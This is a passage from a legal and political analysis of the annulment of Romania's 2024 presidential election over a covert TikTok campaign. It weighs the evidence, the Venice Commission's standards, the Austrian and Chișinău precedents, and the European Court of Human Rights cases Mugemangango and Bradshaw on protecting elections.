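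The judges mentioned AI several times in the ruling, always alongside digital technologies in general, but identified no AI system, synthetic video or AI-written post. They also did not base the annulment on Russian involvement, although commentators often describe the ruling as a finding of foreign interference.

The Constitutional Court of Romania (2024) annulled the entire electoral process, not only the first round, and ordered the government to set a new date and calendar, so candidates had to register again. It also extended Iohannis's term, which was due to end on 21 December, until a successor took the oath. The constitution expressly allows an extension by law in case of war or catastrophe, but the judges relied on a different clause, under which a president serves until the next one is sworn in. Selejan-Gutan points out that this clause was written for elections held on time.

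### The evidence, strongest first

The undeclared spending is the best-documented breach. Georgescu reported no expenses, but Bogdan Peșchir, a programmer and cryptocurrency trader known on TikTok as "bogpr", was paying people who promoted Georgescu. VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, reports that the intelligence services had identified $381,000 in payments to TikTok users. A South African agency also offered influencers up to $1,000 per video.

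On 9 October 2026 prosecutors indicted Peșchir on 874 acts of corrupting voters. According to Cotidianul's *Bogdan Peșchir, finanțatorul campaniei lui Georgescu, trimis în judecată* (2026), he allegedly sent 868 TikTok gifts worth $251,065 to 105 users between 13 October 2024 and 27 November 2024, which was three days after the vote. TikTok gifts are virtual tokens that viewers buy and recipients can turn into money. He allegedly also made six cryptocurrency transfers worth $39,160 to two people. He remains free while he awaits trial in Brașov.

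Prosecutors say Bogdan Peșchir paid influencers 390 lei (under €80) for every 20,000 users to support Georgescu during long livestreams, and steered the topics they discussed. Pușcaș (2026) reports in *Bogdan Peschir, financier of Calin Georgescu's TikTok campaign, indicted for bribing voters* that the payments were disguised as fees for creative work. Viewers who declared for Georgescu also received gifts, and others came to expect gifts in return for their votes. Prosecutors also accuse Peșchir of paying people to recruit voters among those close to them.

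If the indictment is right, at most 107 people received this money, so direct bribery cannot explain two million votes. A large effect would have to come from people who watched the live sessions, and a list of payments does not show how many of them changed their minds.

Records published in October 2026 help address whether Georgescu knew, a question the judges had largely passed over. According to Pricop's *Stenograme din dosarul finanțatorului campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu* (2026), Peșchir made the first contact, through a volunteer who was helping to collect signatures. Mediafax's *„Le-am dat șah-mat la TikTok. Punem președinte nou”* (2026) reports that he said he had money and ways to push live broadcasts up TikTok's rankings, and that word of his role reached Georgescu and the campaign coordinator. Pricop also reports that someone using Georgescu's account told Peșchir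 they were deleting their conversation and advised him to do the same. That person may not have been Georgescu, and a trial court has yet to test this material. If it proves accurate, it is much better evidence against Georgescu than anything the judges had in 2024.

The evidence of coordinated accounts is also fairly strong, though estimates of their number vary. The intelligence services reported 25,000 TikTok accounts and an undeclared campaign costing €1 million, and EDMO's *Analysis of social media presence of Romanian presidential candidates* repeats these figures. The best check on them from outside Romania is *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025) by VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference. It examines how operators manipulated TikTok's ranking system and used influencers, and whether anyone could do the same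 in France.

VIGINUM works from publicly accessible content, so its observations of the platform did not depend on the Romanian files. Spotmedia's *France: Large-scale manipulations* reports that VIGINUM concluded several thousand accounts had acted together to raise Georgescu's visibility. His followers and views tripled between 10 and 24 November, according to Ernst's *French institute VIGINUM releases report on digital interference in Romania's presidential elections*. Companies with ties to Ukraine had paid some of the influencers. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account of Russian payments, although a company's ties do not show who its client was.

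Part of the influencer campaign may have started with Georgescu's opponents. In December 2024 the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that tax officials had traced a set of influencer videos to a campaign paid for by the National Liberal Party, which was then in government and had its own candidate, Nicolae Ciucă. The influencers described an ideal president without naming anyone, and commenters supplied Georgescu's name. The party acknowledged hiring an agency but denied intending to help him. The claim has since reappeared in the prosecutors' case. Buciu (2026), in *Stenograme*, writes that Ciucă's campaign was diverted and adapted to support Georgescu. The payment is well supported, but it remains unclear who diverted the campaign and whether they planned to from the start.

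If Snoop's report is correct, some of what looked like a hostile state's influence operation was a governing party's own advertising. That would not excuse the unlabelled videos or the declaration of zero spending. Snoop published its report two weeks after the annulment, which shows the danger of judging an operation within two days of seeing the files.

The cyberattacks are a poor reason to doubt the vote. Romania's domestic intelligence service reported more than 85,000 attempts to exploit weaknesses in election computer systems, but many of these may have been automated probes of the kind any government website receives. Romanians vote on paper, and the partial recount found no fraud. The attacks may mean that somebody wanted to disrupt the election, but nobody has shown that they changed any votes.

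The public record is weakest on Russia's role in the TikTok campaign. The intelligence services based their case largely on the campaign's resemblance to earlier Russian operations. According to EDMO, they also reported technical infrastructure linked to Russia that distributed content in 19 countries. In September 2025 the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, said his office had proved "beyond any doubt" that Horațiu Potra, an alleged paramilitary leader close to Georgescu, had links to Russia. Marica (2025), in *Case involving ex-presidential candidate Călin Georgescu is "most serious in 35 years"*, lists letters in Russian, trips to Moscow and meetings with the Russian ambassador. These contacts are relevant to Potra's links with Russia, but they don't show who ran the TikTok accounts.

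Russia had an obvious interest in a Romanian president hostile to NATO, and it may well have helped such a candidate. Much of the commentary treated that possibility as a fact, and the figures it cited grew as they were repeated.

| Source of the figure | Accounts promoting Georgescu | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence services, December 2024 | 25,000 | €1 million campaign, including $381,000 from Peșchir |
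| Verfassungsblog's *A Troubling Triumph in Romania*, December 2024 | More than 600,000 | €50 million in cryptocurrency |
| VIGINUM, February 2025 | Several thousand | No figure |
| Charges against Peșchir, March 2025 | No figure | $879,000 |
| Prosecutor general, September 2025 | 20,000 on TikTok | No figure |
| Indictment of Peșchir, October 2026 | No figure | $290,000 |

The figures measure different things, and an indictment covers only what prosecutors think they can prove. Even so, the sum alleged against Peșchir fell by two-thirds between his arrest and his indictment, while the number of alleged acts rose from 265 to 874.

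### How much was automated

VSquare divides the campaign's participants into three groups. Fake accounts liked, shared and commented on posts. Real supporters coordinated outside TikTok, mainly on Telegram and Discord. Influencers with large and small audiences took money to spread the content. DFRLab found that a Telegram network served as an unofficial command hub, closely linked to the official campaign. Only the fake accounts clearly involved automation, and people organised and paid for the rest.

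Florența gave the most specific account of the automated activity, saying that some 20,000 automated accounts became active on TikTok one day before the first round and posted more than two million comments, or about 100 each. If the date is right, they became active too late to have caused a rise that had been under way for two weeks, but they may have helped the videos reach a wider audience in the last hours.

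Automated accounts need not involve AI, since a simple script can post the same comment 100 times. Florența also said that much of the promotion on social media was generated with AI, according to Romania Insider's *Former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu sent to trial*. The public record does not show how much, which posts, or whether the AI-made posts did better than the rest. Nothing in that record resembles the AI swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe. The campaign was closer to classic coordinated inauthentic behaviour, with a large budget for influencers.

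The experiments on AI persuasion therefore provide little direct evidence about this case, but they suggest why the campaign might have worked better than most influence operations. Few voters had firm views of Georgescu, and real influencers supplied the audience that automated accounts usually lack. But nobody knows how many votes the hidden part of the campaign won for Georgescu, who finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu in third place.

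### Georgescu's exclusion and the rerun

The annulment restarted the election for every candidate, and Georgescu was at first free to run again. Polls in early 2025 put him at around 40 percent. On 9 March the Central Electoral Bureau rejected his candidacy, and two days later the Constitutional Court upheld the decision. Drawing on the Șoșoacă ruling and the annulment, the officials reasoned that someone who had broken the electoral rules so badly that the election had to be annulled could not be trusted to defend the constitution.

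Excluding Georgescu was harsher on him and his supporters than the annulment, because it took away a choice that voters could otherwise have made again. The annulment ruling had concerned the election as a whole, so the judges never had to determine Georgescu's personal responsibility in proceedings where he could defend himself. Three months later, the officials treated that responsibility as established, although no criminal court had convicted him.

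George Simion, another far-right candidate, took Georgescu's place as the main opponent of the established parties and appeared beside him on polling day. Simion won the first round on 4 May with 41 percent. Nicușor Dan, the pro-EU mayor of Bucharest, beat him in the run-off on 18 May by 53.6 percent to 46.4. In five weeks of monitoring before the vote, Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin research organisation, still found 323 TikTok accounts that impersonated candidates or parties (*323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy*).

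Simion then asked the Constitutional Court to annul the rerun too, alleging the same kind of foreign interference as in December. The judges unanimously rejected his request. He had far less evidence than the intelligence services had supplied in 2024, but the judges had never said how much evidence an annulment requires, so losing candidates have little basis for judging when such a request is hopeless.

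### The criminal cases against Georgescu

In February 2025 prosecutors charged Georgescu with six offences, including making false declarations about his campaign finances and founding a fascist and antisemitic organisation, according to The Record's *Romanian prosecutors issue charges against pro-Russia candidate in annulled election*. VSquare noted that the early charges did not concern the TikTok campaign itself. A separate case over propaganda for the Legionary movement, also known as the Iron Guard, had a hearing in Bucharest on 3 November 2026, according to Capital's *UPDATE Decizie importantă în instanță pentru Călin Georgescu*.

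The most serious charge is complicity in an attempted coup. Prosecutors say that Potra's group planned to stir up unrest and overthrow the government after the annulment, and that police stopped its members before they reached Bucharest. Searches turned up $3.3 million in cash, 25 kilograms of gold and 50 grenades, according to Romania Insider. Georgescu denies any part in the plot but admits visiting a farm in Ciolpani that features in the case. Știrile ProTV's *Călin Georgescu și Horațiu Potra ajung din nou în fața judecătorilor* (2026) reports that he, Potra and 20 other defendants were before the Bucharest Court of Appeal on 11 November 2026.

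Georgescu spent much of that month in custody in a further investigation, for fraud, according to Realitatea.NET's *Călin Georgescu, din nou în fața instanței* (2026). On 23 November appeal judges moved him to house arrest, and dozens of supporters met him at his villa (Buciu, 2026, *Călin Georgescu a ieșit din Arest*). The court was due to hear further appeals from both him and the prosecutors two days later (Ciobanu and Voicu, 2026, *Curtea de Apel Bucureşti, aşteptată să ia o nouă decizie*).

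Supporters of the annulment sometimes cite these cases as vindication. A coup conviction would confirm that Georgescu was dangerous, which is the traditional test in militant democracy. But the alleged plot was a response to the annulment, so it cannot have been a reason for it. The fraud case is a separate matter. Peșchir's trial matters most because it should test in open court whether somebody bought support for Georgescu and whether the campaign knew.

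### Was the annulment justified?

Simina Tănăsescu, who took part in the ruling and is now president of the Constitutional Court, said in November 2026 that the annulment had drawn the world's attention to the risks of digital technologies and AI (Ilie, 2026, *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*). But a month later, on the annulment's second anniversary, former court president Augustin Zegrean called it a black stain on the court's history (Novacovici, 2026, *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR*).

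Tănăsescu is right about the attention, but the ruling's influence doesn't show that it was correct. A better defence starts with a gap in Romanian law, which dealt with fraud in the vote but had no workable procedure for a hidden campaign discovered between two rounds. If the judges had waited, Romanians might have elected a president who reached the run-off because of illegal funding, and removing a sitting president would have been much harder than rerunning an election. *The Annulment of the 2024 Romanian Presidential Election* (2025), a law journal article, finds that the ruling fits European standards that permit annulment in exceptional circumstances, though it also takes the charge of judicial overreach seriously.

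Defenders can also say that a causal test would reward secrecy. The better an operation hides its audience, the harder it is to prove that it changed votes, so a court that insisted on proof would never act against the most skilful operators. This argument is serious, but every close or surprising election involves some illegal spending or fake accounts, so a court that needs no evidence of effect can choose which results to cancel.

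Critics have a stronger case on procedure. The judges annulled the vote four days after validating it, relying on notes from agencies that answer to the government or the president, and heard no reply from the candidate they blamed. Lasconi, who lost her place in the run-off through no fault of her own, called the ruling illegal. Ciolacu, who had narrowly missed the run-off, called the annulment "the only correct solution". Both reactions matched the speakers' interests, so neither is strong evidence of whether the ruling was lawful.

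A postponement might have met most of these objections. The run-off could have waited a few weeks while Georgescu answered the allegations, experts examined the accounts, and investigators found out who had paid for which videos. The law did not provide for a postponement, but it did not provide for extending the president's term either, and the judges did that anyway. Under the proportionality test, the illegal campaign was reason enough to act, but the judges had not shown that it was necessary to cancel the whole election at once on the basis of untested files.

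### Trust after the annulment

Verfassungsblog's *A Troubling Triumph* predicted that the ruling would give Georgescu's supporters a rallying cry and deepen polarisation. There were early signs of this. *Undermining democracy* (2024), by researchers at BROD, the Bulgarian-Romanian observatory of digital media, recorded a surge in calls to protest and in false stories. Thousands demonstrated against the annulment in January 2025, and Iohannis resigned in February as parliament prepared to vote on suspending him. The Economist Intelligence Unit downgraded Romania from a "flawed democracy" to a "hybrid regime" in its 2024 index, citing the annulled election. That rating reflects expert judgement rather than Romanian voters' confidence.

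The annulment and Georgescu's exclusion did not shrink the far-right vote. Georgescu and Simion together won about 37 percent in November 2024, and Simion alone won 41 percent in the first round in May. The vote may have grown in protest, or because Simion had fewer rivals. People also kept voting. First-round turnout was 53 percent both times, and it reached 65 percent in the May run-off. Some of those voters presumably came out because they trusted the process, and others because they were angry with it.

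## When a court may annul an election over online manipulation

A week after the Romanian ruling, the president of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly asked the Venice Commission when a constitutional court may invalidate an election. Six of the commission's lawyers answered within seven weeks in the *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). They declined to judge the Romanian decision or its facts. The full commission endorsed the report in March 2025. It is not binding, but it is the most direct European guidance on the question.

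### Annulment as a last resort

A judge who annuls an election overrules the people who voted in it. The Venice Commission therefore wants courts to annul elections only in very exceptional circumstances, under conditions the law sets in advance, and only where annulment would do less harm than leaving the flawed result in place. Officials and courts should deal with a breach as soon as it occurs. For example, if they notice unlabelled campaign videos two weeks before polling day, they should act that week.

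The Commission also wants judges to annul as little of an election as possible, sometimes only the vote at a single polling station. This works when a ballot box has been stuffed, but it helps little against an operation on a national platform, which may reach voters in every constituency.

The report gives some support to both sides on whether a court may act without a complaint, as Romania's did. International standards neither require nor forbid it. A court with a duty to guard elections might seem useless if it learned of major fraud and had to wait for somebody to complain. But losing candidates usually do complain when they have evidence, and a court that can act at any time makes the deadlines for complaints pointless. Courts also normally can't choose their cases. The Commission calls the power to annul on a court's own initiative "an enormous power" and wants a clear legal basis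 for it.

The Romanian judges relied on a general clause about supervising presidential elections. In the commentary *Venice Commission*, the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH argues that this clause was not enough, because the law on the Constitutional Court lets it act on its own initiative only over proposals to amend the constitution. The group concludes that the annulment violated several of the standards in the Venice Commission's report. That conclusion is APADOR-CH's own, and parts of the report favor the judges. The Commission accepts that a court with a mandate to validate an election must logically be able to invalidate it. It also accepts that important new evidence may justify reopening a result after the deadlines have passed, so the judges' change of mind within four days was not improper in itself.

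The report is stricter about evidence. A court must identify the violations and the proof of each, and it may use classified intelligence only as context, never as the sole basis for annulment. President Iohannis had declassified the Romanian notes two days before the ruling, so the judges could say they relied on public documents. But the rule exists so that other people can check the findings, and declassification let Romanians read the intelligence services' conclusions without giving them a way to test them.

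### Campaign messages and campaign money

The Venice Commission finds it "currently hard to see" how the form or content of a candidate's messages could justify annulling an election, although it leaves room for limits on speech such as incitement to hatred. Candidates routinely call each other's statements disinformation, and most campaign statements are value judgments that freedom of expression protects. In the Commission's view, breaches of the rules on campaign funding and transparency, including the labelling of messages, can justify annulment, whether online or offline, if they are serious enough to have influenced the outcome.

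If a candidate falsely says that a rival will cut pensions, the rival can answer and, in some countries, ask a judge for a correction. If a businessman secretly pays a hundred influencers to repeat the claim, the payments could break the law even if the claim were true. A judge can establish who paid whom, or that a label was missing, without deciding whether a political claim is true.

Among the Romanian court's reasons, Georgescu's declaration of zero spending fits easily with the breaches that can count toward annulment. The voters' right to be "correctly informed" is harder to include, even though the judges took it from the Commission's own declaration on digital technologies. The urgent report uses the same phrase, but to mean a right of access to all kinds of information. That right doesn't entitle voters to a campaign free of falsehoods, and a court that read it that way would again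 be judging the content of messages.

The Venice Commission points out that a candidate may do well on social media without breaking any rule, and that judges will find it hard to decide when support from other users counts as part of the candidate's campaign. The Commission also includes interference by media, private groups and foreign states among the possible grounds for annulment, and notes that Malta's constitution expressly lists foreign influence.

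AI swarms are hard to fit into this scheme. An enthusiast who runs a few hundred invented personas on a home computer may spend too little to breach any funding limit, so only a transparency rule could cover the deception. The Commission suggests that states might forbid parties and candidates from campaigning anonymously and ban some paid political advertising that relies on automated mass distribution or AI targeting. Until a parliament passes such a law, a court may have no violation on which to base an annulment.

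### Could have changed, or did change

Once a court has found a breach, it must decide whether the breach "may have affected the outcome", which is the test in the Venice Commission's older code of electoral practice. The urgent report keeps that test and adds that the threshold should be high. There must be genuine and objective doubt about the result, but a court should not require proof that the result changed. When a court acts on its own initiative, it must itself explain why it thinks the breach may have had this effect.

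National tests vary within those limits. The Commission lists Norway and Romania among the states that appear to require that an effect be more likely than not. Germany's Constitutional Court asks whether general experience suggests a concrete and not entirely remote possibility of one. Austria sets a lower threshold than any of these.

In May 2016 Alexander Van der Bellen beat Norbert Hofer in the run-off for the Austrian presidency by 30,863 votes. Hofer's side challenged the handling of postal ballots. The Austrian Constitutional Court, which had four weeks by law to decide, heard 90 witnesses in public. It found that officials in 14 districts had broken the counting rules, for instance by opening envelopes too early or without the party-nominated members who were supposed to watch. According to the court's press release, 77,926 votes were affected.

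The Austrian Constitutional Court (2016) counted 77,769 ballots affected by breaches of the counting rules in 11 of the districts, took them out of both candidates' totals, and then notionally gave all of them to Hofer. That put him 53,738 votes ahead, so the breaches could have changed the result. No witness had seen any sign of manipulation. Van der Bellen's side objected that such a shift was absurdly improbable, and the numbers support this. Leaving spoiled ballots aside, cheats would have had to turn about 15,400 Hofer votes into Van der Bellen votes, more than a third of Van der Bellen's postal votes in those districts. The judges replied that probability was irrelevant, because the counting rules exist to make fraud impossible, including fraud by the state that organises the election, and because a citizen can hardly ever prove a particular act of tampering.

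The Austrian Constitutional Court was willing to annul an election on a mere possibility, but not because of persuasion by private people. Hofer's side had also complained that voters posted their completed ballot papers on social media and put pressure on others. The court held that the principle of free elections protects voters from influence by the state and does not aim to prevent purely private influence, even on large numbers of people. Its second ground for annulment did concern voters' opinions, but in that case the authorities themselves had passed early results to the media before the polls closed. On this reasoning, a TikTok campaign by private supporters would not have been a reason to annul, however many people it reached.

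Austrians voted again in December 2016, and Van der Bellen won by more, with 53.8 percent.

### The Chișinău mayoral election

In June 2018 Andrei Năstase, an opposition politician, won the run-off for mayor of Moldova's capital by 12,643 votes. On polling day he had posted a Facebook video urging people to vote. According to *The Mayor Who Never Was*, an investigation by the Moldovan newspaper ZdG, he did not suggest whom to vote for. His opponent, Ion Ceban, complained that Năstase had broken the ban on campaigning that day, and the city court refused to confirm the result. The Polish Institute of International Affairs reports in *Annulment of the Election of the Mayor of Chişinău* that the court held Ceban had broken the same ban, although nobody had complained about him.

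Accounts of the test differ. PISM reports a finding that the video could have had a significant impact on voters, while AP reports that the appeal judges concluded the messages had affected the outcome. It is hard to see how anyone could have established the second. To account for Năstase's lead, his video would have had to bring out at least 12,643 supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home, and more if Ceban's appeal also brought out supporters. Even a test that sounds strict does little to restrain judges if they don't have to show how the evidence meets it.

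Moldova's Supreme Court upheld the annulment on 25 June, leaving Chișinău with an acting mayor until the next scheduled election, according to *Moldovan Supreme Court Upholds Decision To Void Chisinau Mayoral Election Amid Protests* (2018). The EU and the United States criticised the decision, and the president of the Council of Europe's Congress of Local and Regional Authorities questioned its transparency and proportionality (*Congress President expresses concern after the invalidation of the elections in Chisinau*, 2018). In October 2019, 12 days before the next election, the Chișinău Court of Appeal reversed the decision and declared Năstase the elected mayor. He was deputy prime minister by then, so the reversal is weak evidence that the courts had become more independent.

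The Austrian judges set a very low threshold for annulment, but they counted the affected ballots and published their arithmetic, so anyone could see why they annulled the result. In Chișinău, the breach was encouraging people to vote, and its alleged effect was on turnout, so there were no specific affected ballots to count.

### Romania's first round as a worked example

In the first round of Romania's election, Georgescu received 2,120,401 votes, Lasconi 1,772,500 and Ciolacu 1,769,760, and the top two advanced to the run-off. The hidden campaign could have carried Georgescu into the run-off, or it could have determined his opponent by taking more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi.

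| Result without the hidden campaign | What the voters it won would otherwise have done | Votes needed | Share of Georgescu's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciolacu reaches the run-off instead of Lasconi | Voted for Ciolacu | 2,741 | 0.13% |
| Georgescu misses the run-off | Split almost evenly between Lasconi and Ciolacu | about 232,800 | 11% |
| Georgescu misses the run-off | Stayed at home | about 350,600 | 16.5% |

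The race for second place was close enough to meet a "could have changed" test. If one in 770 Georgescu voters had chosen Ciolacu instead, the run-off would have had a different pair of candidates. Almost any illegal campaign could meet that standard, even one far smaller than the campaign the intelligence services described.

Under a "did change" test, the same figures are inconclusive because nobody knows whom Georgescu's voters would otherwise have supported. If he took more votes from Lasconi than from Ciolacu, as he may have, she would have finished further ahead of Ciolacu without the hidden campaign. Even the intermediate test, "more likely than not", is not met here, because evidence is lacking on whether the campaign widened or narrowed her lead.

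Georgescu's place in the run-off was much safer. A court could start from the number of voters who saw the illegal material and the share of them whose vote it changed. Assuming those voters would otherwise have stayed at home, a campaign that changed one viewer's vote in a hundred would have had to reach about 35 million voters to put him in the run-off, nearly four times the number who took part. If it changed one in ten, 3.5 million would have been enough. The lower rate is closer to the measured effect of ordinary political advertising, but dozens of videos about a little-known candidate may have a larger effect. It is therefore possible, but unproven, that the hidden campaign put him in the run-off.

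The Austrian method treats every affected ballot as if it might have gone the other way. That makes sense for envelopes in an unsupervised room, but it doesn't help limit when a court may annul an election over online manipulation. If the irregularity is a video that may have changed opinions, the affected votes include those of everyone who saw it, and perhaps of their families too, so the total soon exceeds any margin of victory.

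The Romanian court might still have been able to justify its December 2024 annulment under the Venice Commission's test. It would have had to explain which change in the result it had in mind, how many people the unlawful material had reached, and why an effect large enough to cause that change was realistic, but it offered no such calculation. The Commission asks for a transparent method like this when a breach concerns the campaign, because the effect on votes is so hard to quantify.

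### Staged interference

If the threshold for annulment is low, a hostile state could get an election annulled with the same kind of clumsy bot campaign it might stage to get a candidate removed from the ballot. The breach would be real, its scale would be easy to prove, and in a close race it could have changed the result. The attacker wouldn't have to persuade any voters, and could do the same again at the rerun.

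Domestic rivals could try it too. Reports that National Liberal money ended up promoting Georgescu show that an opponent's spending can look like part of a candidate's own operation, whether or not anybody planned it. Austrian law does not guard against this. The Austrian Constitutional Court cites a 1968 ruling that it does not matter whether the party challenging an election was itself responsible for the breach. That rule is tolerable for breaches in a counting room, where the authorities can protect the result by following their own procedures, but they have no comparable control over what people post online.

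A threshold can also be too high. If judges required proof that the result had changed, they could annul an election after a miscount but almost never after a covert campaign, and voters would have a right that courts could rarely enforce against such campaigns. The Venice Commission similarly argues that campaign rules would lose their effect if judges had no remedy even for gross violations.

The Commission says a court must clearly establish the facts of the breach but needs only good reason to think that the breach may have affected the outcome. Mexico's electoral tribunal, which the Commission cites, has set a stricter standard by requiring fully proven violations that are serious, widespread and systematic. Such rules would stop a court from annulling an election over rumours, but an attacker could still commit a serious violation in order to have it discovered.

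To decide whether to annul an election over online manipulation, a court needs to know who was responsible. If the winning candidate's campaign organised the operation or knowingly accepted its help, a realistic possibility that the operation affected the result should be enough, because annulment removes an advantage the campaign gained by breaking the rules. If the candidate had no part in it, the court should require evidence that the operation probably changed the result. This approach has two drawbacks. Some elections would stand even though a hidden operator had tipped them, and campaigns would have a reason not to ask who was helping them.

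The Venice Commission regards outside interference as potentially just as damaging as a candidate's own breach, and suggests that a court unsure of a foreign attack's effects may take the protection of state sovereignty into account. Voters are no less deceived when the candidate is innocent, but a hostile state has more to gain from being caught if it knows that courts will treat its involvement as a reason to annul the election.

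Norway's emergency power is much narrower. Since 2022 its parliament has been able to order a new election by a two-thirds majority, but only if an extraordinary event has prevented a significant part of the electorate from voting. A cyberattack that shut polling stations or false messages that sent people to the wrong place could qualify. Persuasion does not qualify, which removes most of the incentive to stage an influence campaign in order to force a new election. The drawback is that politicians decide, although the two-thirds requirement makes it harder for one side to use the power for its own benefit.

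### The right to a fair procedure

The European Court of Human Rights' leading judgment on election disputes, *Mugemangango v. Belgium* (2020), shows why it matters who decides them. In 2014 Germain Mugemangango's list fell 14 votes short of a threshold that could have given him a seat in the Walloon regional parliament. He asked for a recount of blank, spoiled and disputed ballots. A committee of newly elected members found his complaint justified, but the full parliament rejected it. Members from his own constituency, who might have lost their seats after a recount, took part in that vote.

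The Strasbourg Court found a violation of the right to free elections because the parliament was not impartial and the law set no clear criteria for its decision. Mugemangango had spoken at a public sitting with his lawyer present and had received written reasons, but the Court held that these safeguards were insufficient because the parliament had granted them at its own discretion, when the law should have guaranteed them.

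The Venice Commission applies the same standards to courts that annul elections on their own initiative. Candidates who stand to lose a mandate must be able to submit evidence and arguments, and the safeguards must be stronger where the law gives judges more discretion. Romania's judges had very wide discretion, and they heard no reply from Georgescu. Time pressure partly explains why they didn't, but the Austrian court questioned 90 witnesses within four weeks.

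If the Romanian election had been parliamentary, the annulment would probably have failed the *Mugemangango* test. But Georgescu was running for president, and Article 3 of Protocol No. 1 covers only "the choice of the legislature". It could cover a presidential election if the president had real legislative power, such as the power to initiate and adopt laws or wide control over their passage. The European Court of Human Rights has never found a presidency that qualifies. Romania's president can send a bill back to parliament once, but parliament may then pass it unchanged, so three judges unanimously declared Georgescu's complaint inadmissible in a decision issued on 6 March 2025.

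Georgescu's other arguments also failed. The right to a fair trial under Article 6 covers civil rights and criminal charges, and standing for president is a political right. Without an arguable claim of that kind, he could not complain under Article 13 that he had no remedy. He also invoked freedom of expression and association, but the European Court of Human Rights noted that he had offered no facts or legal arguments to support those complaints. In a *Q&A* (2025), the Court's press office explained that the Court "neither agreed nor disagreed" with the annulment. Politicians who cite the decision as either approval or condemnation of the Romanian ruling are therefore wrong.

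This leaves presidential candidates with much less protection than parliamentary ones. In *Political Party “Patria” and Others v. the Republic of Moldova* (2020), the Strasbourg Court found that Moldova had acted arbitrarily when it disqualified a party three days before a parliamentary election for allegedly using foreign money, an allegation the Court found unsubstantiated. A presidential candidate facing similar accusations could not rely on the article that protected the party, although a presidency may be more valuable to a foreign state than a few seats in parliament. Article 6 does not make up for this. In *Inadmissibility decision concerning Romania* (2026), the Court reported that it had rejected a complaint by another Romanian politician about penalties over the funding of her 2014 presidential campaign, because the penalties were not criminal.

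Freedom of expression may give presidential candidates another ground for complaint. *Application no. 59794/18* (2022) records that Năstase complained under Article 10 that the courts had annulled his election as mayor because of what he wrote on Facebook, and that the European Court of Human Rights put his complaint to the Moldovan government. His election was not for a legislature either, so a presidential candidate whose election was annulled because of campaign videos could make a similar argument. The argument would be weaker if the national court had relied on hidden payments. The Georgescu decision also suggests that judges will not accept a complaint about exclusion from a presidential election merely because a lawyer presents it as one about speech.

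## The state's duty to protect elections: Bradshaw v. the United Kingdom

A court annuls an election after an influence operation has reached voters, but the European Court of Human Rights' *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* concerns what a government must do to protect an election beforehand. Three British politicians argued that their government had breached the right to free elections by failing to investigate Russian interference or to pass adequate laws against it. On 22 July 2025, seven judges unanimously found no violation, but they accepted for the first time that the right can oblige a state to protect its voters from interference by another state. Lawyers call such a duty a positive obligation because it requires the state to act to protect a right, not only to refrain from violating it.

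### Two reports and a refusal

Ben Bradshaw (Labour), Caroline Lucas (Green) and Alyn Smith (Scottish National Party) were members of parliament when they brought the case. They relied on reports by two parliamentary committees.

The House of Commons committee that covered digital policy and the media published the first report in February 2019, after an eighteen-month inquiry into disinformation. It cited researchers who had found 261 widely shared articles with a clear anti-EU bias in Kremlin-aligned coverage of the 2016 Brexit referendum. They put the articles' reach on social media at 134 million potential impressions, four times the figure for the website of Vote Leave, the official pro-Brexit campaign. Potential impressions count how often an article could have appeared on somebody's screen, so they are weak evidence of how many people read it. Ministers said they had seen no evidence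 of "successful" interference, meaning interference that materially affected how people voted. The committee replied that nobody can establish such an effect afterwards, and that the government should at least find out how far foreign states had targeted voters.

The Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, finished the second report in October 2019. The government did not clear it for publication before the December general election, and it came out, with redactions, in July 2020. The committee complained that the government had apparently not looked for Russian interference in the 2016 referendum. American intelligence agencies had produced an assessment within two months of the 2016 presidential election, but the committee had received nothing comparable on the referendum. The committee did not try to measure Russia's effect on the referendum itself,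 a task it thought difficult or impossible. It also found that nobody in government was clearly in charge. The agencies said the culture department led on disinformation, but the department said its role was largely confined to general policy.

The government refused to assess the referendum retrospectively, but acknowledged that Russian actors had "almost certainly" tried to interfere in the 2019 general election by spreading leaked government documents online.

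The three MPs asked the English courts to review the government's failure to order an independent investigation. The courts refused permission at every stage in 2021. One judge objected that a duty to investigate past votes would draw the courts into a "highly politicised and contested exercise". The MPs applied to the European Court of Human Rights in March 2022.

### When the right requires protection

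Until *Bradshaw*, the Strasbourg Court had mostly found violations of the right to free elections when a state restricted who could vote or stand, broke its own electoral law, or gave people no fair way to challenge a breach. In the nearest precedent, from 2012, Russian opposition parties complained of biased television coverage. The Court held that Russia had a duty to open the media to other viewpoints, but that it had done just enough to comply. All the earlier cases concerned conditions that the state had created or that arose within its borders.

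The Court extended the right to free elections to cover foreign interference, reasoning that Convention rights must be practical and effective, and that social media let hostile actors spread disinformation faster and more widely than before. If interference by a hostile state creates a real risk of impairing the "very essence" of electors' rights, the right may require the targeted state to adopt protective measures and keep them under review. The essence of the right is that people can freely express their opinion in choosing a legislature. The threshold is high, and a foreign campaign that misleads some voters about a tax policy would probably not meet it.

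The MPs also wanted the Court to recognise a separate duty to investigate election interference. States already have a duty to investigate when somebody may have been killed, tortured or enslaved, and in some cases of rape or fraud. The purpose of those investigations is to identify and punish whoever did it. The Court declined to create an equivalent duty for elections, reasoning that an investigation into interference mainly establishes the nature and extent of a threat so that the state can respond. A failure to investigate therefore counts only as part of a failure to protect. A "flagrant failure" to investigate credible allegations could raise an issue if it left the state unable to protect its voters.

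Lucas, quoted by the Ukrainian election-monitoring group OPORA, welcomed this as recognition that states will sometimes have a duty to investigate. That reading is generous, since a government that makes a modest effort to investigate will probably avoid being found in violation.

### Evidence of impact and the limits on countermeasures

The judges accepted that nobody can accurately measure how an influence campaign affects individual voters or an election result. They cited similar conclusions from the Intelligence and Security Committee and the Venice Commission's report on annulment. But they held that states need not wait for proof of such effects before acting, and should not remain passive when there is evidence of a threat.

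In *Bradshaw*, the Court wrote that states need not wait until a threat is "sufficiently established and imminent". This went further than its ruling on the ban of Turkey's Refah party, which allowed early intervention only once national courts had established such a danger. The judgment's opening summary, which does not bind the Court, keeps the stricter version. The looser wording makes sense for general precautions, such as requiring online advertisements to name their sponsor, but it would be dangerous as a basis for removing a candidate.

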